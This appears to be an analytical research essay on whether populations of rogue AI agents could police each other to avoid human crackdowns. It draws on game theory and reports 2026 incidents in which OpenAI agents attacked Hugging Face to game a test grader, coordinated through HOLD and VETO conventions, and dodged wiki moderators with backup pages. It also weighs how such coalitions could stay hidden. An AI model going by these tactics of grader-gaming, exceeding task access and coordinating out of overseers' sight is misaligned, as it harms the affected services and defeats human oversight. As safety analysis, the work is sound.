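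Reducing what an agent loses by policing doesn't fully solve the problem. If a bystander loses only 0.5 by stopping the attack, it would do so if it were sure that nobody else would. But if all the bystanders reason the same way and act at random because they can't coordinate, each is willing to wait only if there's at least an even chance that somebody else will act. In the resulting equilibrium, the attack goes unopposed about half the time with 999 bystanders, but only a quarter of the time with two. The larger group therefore protects itself less well, although it has far more to lose.

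An agent with a large stake might police defectors on everyone's behalf. A block of 200 copies working towards one goal would jointly expect to lose 200 units to defectors, so it would willingly give up 5 to police them. A population made up of a few large blocks could therefore be easier to police than a population of 1,000 unrelated agents. But a large block might also set rules that mainly benefit itself.

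Agents could instead share the cost. In some of the communities that Ostrom describes, users take turns as monitors, and in others they all pay into a fund that employs one. A charge of 0.005 per agent would raise the 5 from 1,000 agents, but somebody would have to make them pay. Sugaya and Wolitzky sketch a proof that voluntary payments are not enough in a large population if the cost per member stays the same as the population grows, because each member can understate how much it values the service and hardly affect whether it goes ahead. Reading every agent's logs would have this kind of constant cost per member. A single alarm system that warns everybody would be easier to fund, because its cost per agent falls as the population grows.

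Monitoring takes the least effort when it is a side effect of something agents already do. In an extract from her 1990 book, reproduced by Rosano, Ostrom describes farmers who take turns using irrigation water. They watch each other because each wants a full turn, so monitoring takes no extra effort. Someone who catches a rule-breaker may also gain prestige, and the users watch the official guards too. Rogue agents that share hardware could be in a similar position. If they relied on a few captured GPUs, as the weaker machines in Guan and colleagues' worm experiment did, an agent that controlled one of the GPUs could see the others' requests and refuse to answer them.

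### Ways to stop a defector

How an agent might stop a defector depends on what the defector needs and how much the police know about it.

| Method | Can it stop an agent with nothing to lose? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from shared resources | Only if the attack requires those resources | Excluded agents have less reason to hold back |
| Force | Yes, if it reaches every copy in time | Humans may mistake it for an attack |
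| Payment | Sometimes, if the agent wants something others can give | Others may threaten attacks to get paid |
| Inspection of code and commitments | No, because the agent can refuse | Inspection may miss what the agent will really do |
| Reporting to humans | Yes, if humans believe the report and act quickly | Humans may also find the informer |

To stop an attacker by force, the police have to reach every copy of it. If it has ten copies and the police have a 90% chance of finding each, they find all ten only 35% of the time. They would also have to break into the machines the copies run on, which belong to people. A hosting company that discovers the break-in may see two rogue agents fighting on its servers and shut down everything it can find, which is the kind of crackdown the policing was meant to prevent.

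Agents could also punish a suspect more quietly, by no longer sharing processor time, stolen passwords or software flaws with it. Whether this is enough depends on how much an agent benefits from the others. In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (2023), Sugaya and Wolitzky drop the anonymity condition and find that the others must be able not only to identify a defector but also to push its payoff below the population's average. Otherwise, cooperation again becomes impossible in large populations that are likely to contain bad apples.

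In one example, players who know each other's identities meet in pairs, and helping a partner also benefits everybody else. Refusing to help a defector works if this wider benefit is small, because the defector misses most of what the others enjoy. If the wider benefit is large, the defector does well even when nobody helps it directly. For rogue agents, the absence of a crackdown is a large benefit of this kind, and every agent enjoys it even if the others won't trade with it. Exclusion is therefore a serious threat only to agents that gain a lot from trading with the others.

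Rewards have a similar problem. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that players who can send each other money, but cannot impose fines, still fail to provide a public good in a large population. Some players must pay whatever others receive as a reward, so rewards do not lower a defector's payoff relative to the average. Compulsory fines can solve the problem because they take money from the defector. Agents could collect a fine if each had left a deposit with a third party they all trusted, but not if the defector kept its money in a wallet only it controlled.

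Paying off a single attacker may still be worthwhile. An agent that expects a net gain of 1 from attacking would accept slightly more than 1 not to attack, and the others would save 999. However, once agents know that threats earn money, every agent has a reason to make one. Paying all 1,000 agents would cost as much as the expected damage from the attack.

### Reading each other's code

Programs might be able to inspect each other's code before they make a deal, something people cannot do with each other's minds. In what game theorists call a program equilibrium, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, so both programs cooperate. If one player submitted a different program, the other player's program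 would defect. Neither player therefore gains by changing its program, even though there are no later rounds in which to punish defection.

The simplest version, in which an agent cooperates only with an identical program, is fragile because one extra space in the code makes two programs different. Agents of different makes would need programs that recognise any partner that will reliably cooperate, which is much harder. A language model's intentions also aren't written out in its billions of weights, and its behaviour depends on its instructions and memory too. Even a perfect reading is useless if the agent hands over one file and runs another, so the agents would need trusted hardware or a third party to confirm what is running.

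Superintelligent systems might overcome these obstacles. *A Common-Sense Case* argues that AIs able to specify their values precisely could build a joint successor that pursues a weighted mixture of those values, check its code, and give it all their resources. The successor would then keep the peace between them. Rogue agents that still depend on humans may be far less capable than this.

Inspection would help agents form a trustworthy group, but it does nothing about an agent that refuses to be inspected. In a population of 10,000, a group could verify 9,900 agents and still have to worry about the other 100. The group could treat every refusal as suspicious, but some agents would refuse only because revealing their code would make them easier to hack or find.

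### Reporting a defector to humans

An agent too weak to stop an attacker could tell humans where to find it. Humans can disconnect a server or cut off its power. Few rogue agents could do either without breaking the law more conspicuously than the attacker. Sending a report also takes almost no effort.

The main risk for an informer is exposure. A useful report contains details that only somebody close to the attacker could know, and investigators may ask where it came from. Suppose the report would prevent the attack, and being found and shut down would be as bad for the informer as a crackdown. If the attack has a 50% chance of causing a crackdown, reporting is worthwhile when the risk of being found and shut down is below 50%. If the attack has only a 10% chance of causing one, that risk has to be below 10%. The report might also alert humans to a population of rogue agents they had not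 known about, and so cause a crackdown anyway.

An anonymous tip is safer for the informer but easier to ignore. An agent could also send a false one to get rid of a competitor. Humans could make honest reports more likely by promising to leave informers alone, but a rogue agent would have little reason to believe the promise.

The possibility of reporting also affects how agents make rules. Ostrom notes that groups without official recognition have survived for long periods, but have had to change their rules almost entirely by unanimous agreement. Otherwise, members who lost a vote could ask the authorities to intervene. A rogue population would face the same problem, because any agent that disliked a new policing rule could threaten to reveal the others. The threat would protect minorities, but it would also let one agent block a rule that the other 999 needed.

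### What human threats do to the group

The way humans threaten agents can influence whether the agents police each other. In 1996, the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin modelled how two ethnic groups can live in peace even though individuals from different groups sometimes cheat each other. They describe two kinds of equilibrium, with real examples of each. In the first, any dispute would spiral into conflict between the groups, and fear of this keeps people from cheating. In the second, which they call in-group policing, people ignore an offence by a member of the other group because they expect that group to find and punish the culprit itself.

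In-group policing makes sense when insiders know more than outsiders. If humans would identify the offending agent in one case out of five and other agents would do so in four out of five, a penalty of 10 carries an expected loss of 2 under human enforcement and 8 under enforcement by agents. In-group policing also works better when accidents happen, since one bad act does not have to start a conflict between the groups.

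The arrangement works only if humans wait long enough for the agents to punish culprits and can see that they have done so. After a serious attack, humans might not wait. The agents also have to be a group whose members know more about one another than outsiders do. Thousands of copies on one platform might know each other well, but an agent on a rented server may know less about an unfamiliar agent on a hijacked television box than a human network engineer does.

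The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn modelled how groups respond to collective sanctions from an outside authority. In his models, all members start out preferring to break the authority's rule. Collective punishment can lead them to control each other, but they may also use their influence over each other to organise resistance, or do nothing.

Suppose rogue agents face a 90% chance of a crackdown in which each would lose 10 units, so doing nothing has an expected loss of 9. Policing one another takes 1 unit from each agent but lowers the chance of a crackdown to 20%, for a total expected loss of 3. If the agents resist together, each loses nothing if they succeed and 10 units if they fail, so resistance is better than policing only if its chance of success is above 70%. If the agents are bad at policing and can lower the chance of a crackdown only to 60%, the total expected loss from policing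 rises to 7, and resistance is better if its chance of success is above 30%. A collective sanction is therefore most likely to cause a revolt in a population that cannot control its members.

Heckathorn found that mutual control is more stable when the outside punishment is strong and when members have a lot of influence over each other and can use it easily. In his equations, very small groups generally do best, though the best size grows when the outside authority rarely detects offences. A large population might do better if small groups policed their own members and dealt with each other through representatives, much as Ostrom found in large irrigation systems. In Heckathorn's models, variety among members helps when they care little about cooperating on average, but it can sharply reduce cooperation when they care more and can also pressure each other to resist.

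Members do not have to be sincere to start controlling one another. They can press others to obey a rule while breaking it themselves, which Heckathorn calls hypocritical compliance, and the pressure may eventually make everybody obey. A rogue agent that steals processor time could still have good reason to stop its neighbour from attacking a hospital. Some criminal groups restrain their own members for similar reasons.

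### Whether agents with different goals would cooperate

Policing on this scale would require agents with different goals to work together. *A Common-Sense Case* argues that AIs with conflicting goals would cooperate against humans even if they distrusted each other. It compares humans to a tribe that tries to play two rival colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they negotiate faster and more often with each other than with the tribe. Each learns about the tribe's offers and outbids them, and eventually they agree to exploit the tribe together. The essay also raises the more speculative possibility that very capable AIs would come to reason so similarly that each could predict the others' choices and cooperate without communicating.

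A reader who replied to the essay expects two camps instead. AIs whose goals partly match human interests would find it natural to cooperate around those interests, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War. AIs with other goals might form an opposing alliance, but only out of necessity. On this view, some agents would police others on behalf of humans, not merely to avoid a crackdown.

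*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* is less optimistic about AIs reaching agreement. It argues that negotiations between powerful AI systems could fail catastrophically, even if each system did what its developers wanted, and that humans cannot safely leave the AIs to solve this themselves. Similar failures could occur over smaller matters such as policing. Suppose stopping an attacker takes 10 units of resources, and the attack would destroy 8 units belonging to each of two groups. Both groups would gain by contributing 5. But each could refuse to contribute more than 2, on the grounds that the other would be no worse off contributing the remaining 8 than if the attack went ahead. If both refuse, the attack goes ahead.

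A rule against provoking humans is probably among the easier things for agents to agree on. Every agent that wants to keep running benefits from it, and they don't have to settle how to divide the future first. There is some precedent for agents restraining and punishing each other. OpenAI's agents sometimes vetoed or held back each other's actions in the 2026 incidents, and experimenters have found that language models will give up some of their own payoff to punish each other in games. Agents that want destruction, or a crackdown on their rivals, have no reason to agree to the rule, so the others would need to be able to stop them without their consent.

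### Policing without needing humans

To stop 99% of attacks by 10,000 agents, a coalition would have to watch machines in many countries, find hidden copies, disable them quickly and settle its own disputes. It could use the same skills to evade human investigators, take over computers and coordinate its own attack. In the condition for restraint, this would raise g, because an attack would be more likely to succeed, and lower L, because the coalition could protect more of what it had. Agents that could police each other well enough to make shared restraint reliable might therefore no longer need to restrain themselves.

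The objection is strong, but a coalition might still be able to police other agents while depending on humans. Policing other software takes access to computers, while self-sufficiency also takes power stations, repairs and chip factories. A coalition could control nearly every rogue agent on the internet and still lose the electricity it runs on if people stopped maintaining the grid. For some period, perhaps a long one, it might be able to enforce restraint while still needing humans too much to abandon that restraint itself.

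During that period, humans would suffer fewer attacks but also get fewer warnings. In the earlier model of 1,000 hostile AIs, a coalition that stopped the premature attacks would keep its plans secret and give its members the ten years they needed. Humans could not easily tell whether the agents were quiet because they meant to leave humans alone or because they were waiting until they no longer needed humans.

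## How OpenAI's agents governed each other in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and they soon developed rules for working together. They ran on OpenAI's systems and OpenAI could stop them, so they weren't rogue agents. But they could ask each other to pause, veto each other's plans and eventually prove who had sent a message. Rogue agents would need similar abilities to police themselves. OpenAI's agents used these abilities mainly to keep their joint projects, including an attack on Hugging Face, running smoothly.

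The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). For it, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the agents' message board.

### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which all downloaded software through the same internal store and could see traces of each other's activity there. Late on 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible used the store to post a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200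 messages.

The agents soon had a way to answer every task, but they expected a grader to check how they had got the answer, because the ExploitGym paper describes such a check. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) points out that they had understood the ExploitGym paper correctly, but that OpenAI's version of the test lacked this check. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mostly in the hope of learning how the grader worked.

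Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it, some perhaps only briefly. Graber counts 684 attackers among the 1,206 agents that ever used the board, or 57%. That share is lower partly because many agents' runs had ended before the attack got going. Agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned that it should continue anyway, because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

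### Holds, vetoes and owners

Hundreds of agents were working on the same projects, so they needed ways to avoid undoing each other's work. They used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO or STOP to tell them to drop an action, and an owner was responsible for a shared file or a line of work. Wijk and colleagues classify about 3,800 messages, out of more than 70,000 messages and files, as coordination, which covers these conventions, plans and assignments. One agent, which had inherited the founder's notes, sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

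The conventions could work quite well. In one team, only one agent was allowed to write to a shared file. The file disappeared and its owner stopped responding. A teammate had a copy, but wondered whether breaking the one-writer rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It recalled that another agent had once waited before stepping in, so it announced a countdown and restored the file when no one vetoed it. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and held off writing to the file.

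A veto also stopped an agent from contacting a human. The agent had found a way to send email from a computer that the agents had broken into, and it considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent replied that emailing a real person would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. Judging by its handle, the objecting agent had also found Hugging Face login details and posted them for everyone to use. Its behavior loosely resembles the hypocritical compliance in Heckathorn's models, because the agent held another agent to a standard while helping with the attack.

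The veto looks only a little like policing. The email might have alerted somebody to what the agents were doing, but the agent objected that it would be improper, not that it would attract attention.

Another agent made a riskier proposal and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it. It allowed only about 40 seconds, got no reply, and went ahead. If each agent that would object reads the board once every ten minutes, at unrelated times, a single objector has a 7% chance of seeing the proposal before the deadline. With ten objectors, the chance that at least one sees it is about 50%. When silence counts as consent, an agent can therefore largely decide the outcome by setting a short deadline.

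Agents also ignored holds. One agent noticed that many others were violating a hold but decided to keep to it. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its hold. It suspected a reckless or malicious agent and wanted to reverse the change and post a veto. Wijk and colleagues describe no penalty for breaking a hold. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, notes that showing these were enforced norms would require a systematic analysis of how agents responded to violations.

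The rules could even make misconduct easier to justify. An agent that had obtained login details for a cloud service noted that the board had no hold on using them, and seems to have concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to.

### What the group asked of its members

Policing requires some agents to give something up for the others. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents free-riding on the shared projects, although the theory of second-order free-riding might predict it. Agents posted discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that could end their own runs. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others, and the first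 agent appears to have gone ahead.

However, many of the volunteers believed they had little to lose, because they had already seen the answer and expected the grader to reject them whatever they did. The recruiters used this as an argument for volunteering. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early after reasoning that its prospects were probably close to zero. By contrast, the agent that had first proposed one type of experiment decided against an ambitious version of its own because it judged the risk to its task too high. So the volunteers are weak evidence that agents with good prospects would risk those prospects to stop a defector.

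The group reacted fastest to behaviour that hurt its own members. When one volunteer fell silent after a risky test, others were telling everybody not to repeat the test within about ten minutes. The harm was immediate and easy to trace to its cause. A crackdown might come weeks after the attack that provoked it, which would make the connection much harder for agents to see.

### Impersonation and signatures

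Any agent could post to the board under any name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and unintentionally set something off. About half an hour later, an agent introduced digital signatures by publishing a key that others could use to check whether a message came from the same sender as earlier ones. It announced that future go-aheads would need a signature. Another 18 agents published keys in the next two and a half hours. By the end of the day, the 19 had sent 429 signed messages.

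Some agents checked the signatures, but at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it. The scheme could protect honest agents from impersonation, but a defector could still have started over with a new key. The scheme also came late, since the eleven most important coordinators of the attack had stopped running the day before.

Simon, who has studied how people communicate during disasters, compares the agents to a crowd that has lost its usual channels. Such crowds gather on whatever channel remains and improvise conventions there. On this reading, a group can coordinate well while holding false beliefs, and even a well-coordinated group with accurate beliefs can exceed what it is authorised to do. The agents made their messages easier to trust while they shared a false belief about the grader. They repeatedly confirmed this belief to each other, but they had all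 got it from the same paper, so signing the messages added no evidence for it.

Rogue agents could make the same mistake about humans. A thousand of them might agree, in properly signed messages, that a crackdown is unlikely, while all relying on the same bad guess.

### Agents that refused, and agents that considered telling a human

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. It concluded that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and that it should stay away from them. A different agent kept attacking but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, because it saw a huge ethical risk. Graber counted 48 agents that were not attacking, out of 565 on the board late on 11 July. Of these 48, 39 had never attacked and nine had stopped. Some of the 48 may have been busy with their own tasks.

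A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none of them did. Some thought reporting it wasn't their job. Others saw no easy way to reach anybody and didn't look for one. A few raised concerns on the message board instead, including one that saw a private key in a log and called for urgent containment.

Even six agents would account for less than 0.5% of the transcripts. Fear of exposure is unlikely to explain why most agents didn't report, since they were already on OpenAI's machines. Most seem not to have thought that they should. Rogue agents built on similar models might not think to report either, even when doing so would save them from a crackdown.

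### Whether the agents foresaw a human response

The threat of a crackdown deters only agents that expect one. The agents in July often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, usually because a check was blocking their next step. They rarely reasoned about being detected by humans, and even the clearest examples of this that Wijk and colleagues found were fairly weak.

In one of these examples, an agent found a useful method and considered not posting it to the board until it had read the data it wanted. It worried that the swarm would use the method and somebody would then fix the weakness. Wijk and colleagues suggest that it may have been thinking of other agents alerting humans, but they doubt that a fix could have come quickly enough to affect it. This is a small version of the externality problem, since the agent realised that others' actions could make it lose access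 it needed. It considered protecting its own access through secrecy but did not consider asking the others to hold back.

When humans did respond, some agents failed to recognise it. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still running. One agent thought a token had expired. Another thought the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. A third told the board that its login no longer worked. In the published extracts, none of the three considers that someone might have noticed the attack.

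The agents were also poor at forecasting things they did care about. Their sandboxes sometimes restarted in waves, and they put a lot of work into finding out when and why. After two large waves, one agent predicted another wave and persuaded other agents to speed up their plans. No wave came at the predicted time. An agent that wrongly predicted a crackdown could likewise persuade others to attack preemptively.

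### What a wiped message board could teach

Two days before the main board, OpenAI had erased the agents' earlier one after their own activity drew the company's attention.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 June | An agent gained administrator access to the software store, where agents were already leaving each other messages |
| 4 July | Heavy traffic from agents caused an outage |
| 5 July | OpenAI began a security investigation; it paused a number of evaluations over the next few days |
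| 6 July | OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI approved a restart of the experiments |
| 8 July | New agents began exchanging messages, and the main board opened late that evening |

For the agents, the wipe was a small crackdown. They had caused an outage, and as a result they lost a resource that many of them shared. New agents found each other within about two days and went on to send more than 70,000 messages and files, although a population that had learned from the wipe might have chosen to send less traffic.

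The new agents probably could not learn from what had happened, because they started without memories of earlier runs and the wipe had destroyed the record they were most likely to find. If any agent had worked out why the outage mattered and left a warning, OpenAI would have erased that too.

After 13 July, a later group of agents rediscovered the main board, learned from their predecessors' surviving messages, and adopted the signing scheme they found there. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this second wave in detail, but its behavior suggests that erasing agents' records can also erase the deterrent effect of a crackdown.

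Training could also pass on lessons, though not necessarily about humans. If a developer trains a model on runs like these, the model learns whatever raised its score. If an agent caused an outage but still scored well, training on that run would not teach later models to avoid outages.

Later models may also read about the incident and learn that OpenAI deactivated the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved, which shut down every copy whether or not it had attacked. But they could also learn that OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert until 19 July, as Graber notes, and conclude that attackers have plenty of time. Rogue agents that ran for months could learn directly from a crackdown if enough of them survived it.

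### Backup pages on DseWiki

In an incident that came to light in September, OpenAI's agents clearly noticed a human trying to stop them. They were working on timed web-research tasks and used DseWiki, a dormant German programming wiki, to share answers and ways around their restrictions. According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), they began posting lists of links there on 24 May, and a moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents came back and made about 13,000 edits in a week.

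On 19 June, agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ, which the moderator would reach last. One agent posted a notice telling readers where to look if the page disappeared. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that some posts also discussed how to impersonate the moderators.

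These agents saw a human response, worked out its pattern and adapted to it, but showed no sign of restraint. The L in the condition for restraint was tiny for them, because an agent could replace a deleted page in seconds. The moderator's deletions therefore gave them a reason to make copies but hardly any reason to stop. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, though there was one more burst in early July.

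The scale of the incident is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits by agents, while Ars Technica reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. One agent could have used several names. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since found more sites where agents gathered. OpenAI disputed that the activity on DseWiki was hacking, according to the AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page.

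It is also unclear how so many agents chose the same obscure wiki. Willison suggested that training may have taught the model where to look, but had no confirmation. If so, the wiki's location could be stored in the model's weights, and agents could still find it after humans had erased every message there.

### Why so many joined at once

For 32 hours on 9 and 10 July, about 22% of the agents on the main board were taking part in the attack, counting early steps such as looking for Hugging Face login details. Over about the next 13 hours, the share rose to 92%. This looks like one of Granovetter's cascades, but Graber argues for a different explanation.

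The argument uses a mean field game, which models a large number of interchangeable players that respond to the population as a whole. Each agent already has the right answer, which is worth 1 if the grader accepts it. Let π be its belief that the grader checks where the answer came from. An agent that does nothing expects to score 1 − π. An attack might find a way to make the answer acceptable, but the agent thinks it might also get the agent shut down with a score of zero. At any moment, attacking pays if

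π(ψ + εaM) > (1 − π)η.

Here ψ is the rate at which an attacker expects to solve the problem for itself, and η is the rate at which it expects attackers to be shut down. M is the number of agents on the board as a share of all that ever join, *a* is how effective attackers are at finding a solution for everybody, and ε is how much an agent cares about the others. The attack is useful only if the grader checks, so π multiplies the benefit. The agent loses something by being shut down only if the grader would have accepted its answer, so 1 − π multiplies the risk.

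If M̄ is the largest value that M reaches, nobody attacks unless π is above

π** = η / (η + ψ + εaM̄).

If ψ = 1, η = 0.5 and the agents care only about themselves (ε = 0), the threshold is 33%. If they care almost as much about each other as about themselves (ε = 0.99) and a = 1, the threshold falls to about 25%, using the actual peak of M̄ = 0.474. Concern for others makes these agents more willing to attack because a successful attack in this model helps the other agents, and there is no crackdown to harm them. In the externality example, concern for others held the agents back.

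If η rises from 0.5 to 5, the threshold goes up to 77%. But no risk of shutdown deters an agent that is certain its answer will be rejected, since it has no score to lose. Graber therefore recommends making the records a grader relies on impossible to alter. Agents would then gain nothing by attacking, and even a small risk of shutdown would deter them unless they were certain of rejection.

In the base model, attacking is a strategic substitute, meaning an agent has less reason to attack when more of the others do. If many agents are already attacking, one of them will probably find a solution that everybody can use, so another agent can wait and avoid the risk. The effect was the opposite in the earlier crackdown examples.

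Graber instead attributes mass participation to public discoveries. Each time an agent announced a new way into Hugging Face, it lowered the threshold of belief above which attacking was worthwhile. All the agents whose beliefs were now above the threshold joined at about the same time, without needing to see each other join.

The evidence for this is mixed. The base model predicts that about 54% of agents attack, close to the actual 57%, but it can't produce the long period in which a steady minority attacked. A simple S-shaped curve with no theory behind it fits the growth in attackers better. The model fits better than that curve once agents have different beliefs and Graber uses the actual times of the discoveries. But no version matches all six features of the attack that the paper tests, and nobody has measured the agents' π.

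The model also cannot explain where the discoveries came from. About a dozen agents made them, roughly a hundred reproduced and packaged them, and about 700 used them. It's reasonable to treat the 700 as interchangeable and individually unimportant, but not the dozen. When Graber let attackers in general produce the discoveries in the model, agents that could anticipate a discovery waited for others to make it. The growth in capability then came a median of 20 hours after the surge it should have caused. The real agents did not wait, which fits how rarely they tried to free-ride.

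If a few agents make an attack possible for everyone else, policing might only have to stop those few. In July, that would have meant stopping a dozen agents instead of 700. But they would have been hard to identify before they made their discoveries, and the agents best placed to recognise them wanted the results.

### How closely these agents resemble a rogue population

Sceptics can reasonably question how much the agents governed each other. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about organisations, and can write about owners, deadlines and vetoes without being well organised. In the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the grader, and it is hard to tell how much their coordination helped them and how much it distracted them. Simon adds that agents may invent the same convention separately because they share training and software,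 so its spread need not mean that they learned it from each other.

The investigation has weaknesses too. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that helped read the transcripts, had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The counts of rare behaviour are probably the least reliable. One of the automated searches missed several agents that had altered their records, so another could have missed agents that thought about telling a human.

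Cooperation was also easier for these agents than it would be in a mixed population. About 95% of them were copies of one model, and the rest were copies of another. They were all taking the same test, and a way to fool the grader would have helped nearly all of them. An OpenAI researcher said their training had included working with other agents in some situations. Agents with different goals would have disagreed more and found it harder to trust a rival's VETO.

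By Graber's figures, half of the agents had less than 17 hours left to run when they reached the board, and almost none had more than four days, so a crackdown a week later would have affected almost none of them. They also never had to find their own hardware, pay for it or keep the people around them from becoming suspicious, because OpenAI provided everything they ran on. Their lack of interest in how humans might react may therefore reflect their short deadlines more than agents' ability to foresee such reactions.

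## Experiments on restraint and punishment in groups of AI agents

It is hard to tell which conditions mattered in the July incidents, because nobody designed them as a test of policing. In an experiment, researchers can add one greedy agent to a group, or let the agents fine each other, and keep everything else the same. The agents usually play for imaginary fish or tokens, but many of these games resemble the position of rogue agents, because each agent gains by taking more and all of them lose if too many do.

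### One greedy agent in a small group

The best-known of these games is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see everybody's catch and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the five can catch a total of 50 tons a month indefinitely. If they catch more, the stock shrinks, and once it falls below five tons it never recovers.

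Most of the 15 models in the 2024 tests ruined the lake, or its equivalent in the grazing and pollution versions of the game, within a month or two. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs.

Piatti and colleagues then added a defector. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a norm before a fifth joined them, with no knowledge of their discussions and instructions to maximise its own profit. Successful runs fell from eight to five, and average earnings fell by almost half. In one run, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less. A difference of three runs is weak evidence, but a later study found much larger effects.

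In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) used groups of four agents and made one a defector from the start. Their software wrote the defector a round-by-round plan, chosen partly because it was hard to detect, and revised it as the other agents reacted. The table shows how often the resource lasted for the whole game.

| Model | No defector | One defector |
|---|---|---|
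| GPT-4o (Piatti and colleagues) | 53% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 33% | 20% |

Defectors that took as much as they could early on destroyed the stock fastest. Those that made false promises were the slowest to do so, apart from agents that only punished others for overfishing. Some defectors hoarded because they feared that others would, and they ruined their groups sooner than those that made false promises.

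In both studies the other agents could only talk. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let five agents make binding laws. An agent could write a law as a short program, and the group voted on it after seeing a preview of its effects. Laws could cap catches, share out savings, or fine or expel members. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round and dropped out permanently if it could not cover a shortfall from its savings.

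When the lake could feed all five agents, the power to make laws raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 52.5% to 75%, but this difference is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When it could not, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%. The agents often proposed expelling a member, which would have left enough for the rest, but they rarely voted for it. Laws whose preview named the member to be expelled made up 17% of all proposals, and only 1.6% of these laws passed.

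Rehm then tested one expulsion law in two forms. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent to be expelled and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a future crisis. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bills 85% of the time when they would expel another agent, but 3% of the time when they would expel Qwen itself.

The members facing expulsion had done nothing wrong, so agents might be more willing to expel a defector. Still, the result suggests that rogue agents would find it easier to agree in advance to disable any attacker than to vote on disabling a particular agent. They might also need to disable members less often if they had savings. When Rehm gave the starving groups a shared treasury of 100 units, they almost stopped proposing expulsions, and all five members survived in 10 of 40 runs. A common fund could similarly help rogue copies that are about to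 lose their hardware and have little reason to hold back.

### Smarter agents and larger teams

More capable agents do not necessarily share a resource better. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for only some of them, such as a set of charging points. The agents ran on tiny language models, which predicted demand from past turnout. If there was room for every agent that came, those that came gained a point and those that stayed away lost one. If too many came, the agents that stayed away gained the point instead.

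The result depended on the ratio of capacity to population. When it was below about 0.5, agents with different models that learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than agents that each flipped a coin weighted to match the capacity. With room for two agents out of seven, the coin-flippers would overload it in about 32% of rounds. Above 0.5, those learning agents overloaded it less often than the coin-flippers, and almost never did so. Johnson also cites tests with much larger commercial models, in which the more capable models again did worse.

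For rogue agents, capacity could mean the amount of theft that humans will tolerate. If humans would tolerate theft by 100 agents out of 1,000, the ratio of capacity to population is 0.1, a level at which varied agents that learn did badly in Johnson's game. The comparison is imperfect because an overload in the game rewarded the agents that stayed away, whereas a crackdown on the whole population would hurt them too. When there was room for only one agent, some agents won 84% of rounds even though too many agents came in about 92% of rounds, so they must have won mostly by staying away.

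Copies tend to decide alike, which is also a problem when they need to make different choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. Groups using a model called Sol completed an average of 6. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.1. Copies might be able to use private numbers in the same way to settle which of them stops a defector, when each would otherwise wait for another to act.

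Larger teams may also leave more of their members idle. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each person had their own agent with a single coordinator that served everybody. In one of its four settings, 4 to 16 researchers had more jobs than their shared computing budget could cover. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator and 7% for teams that could not communicate.

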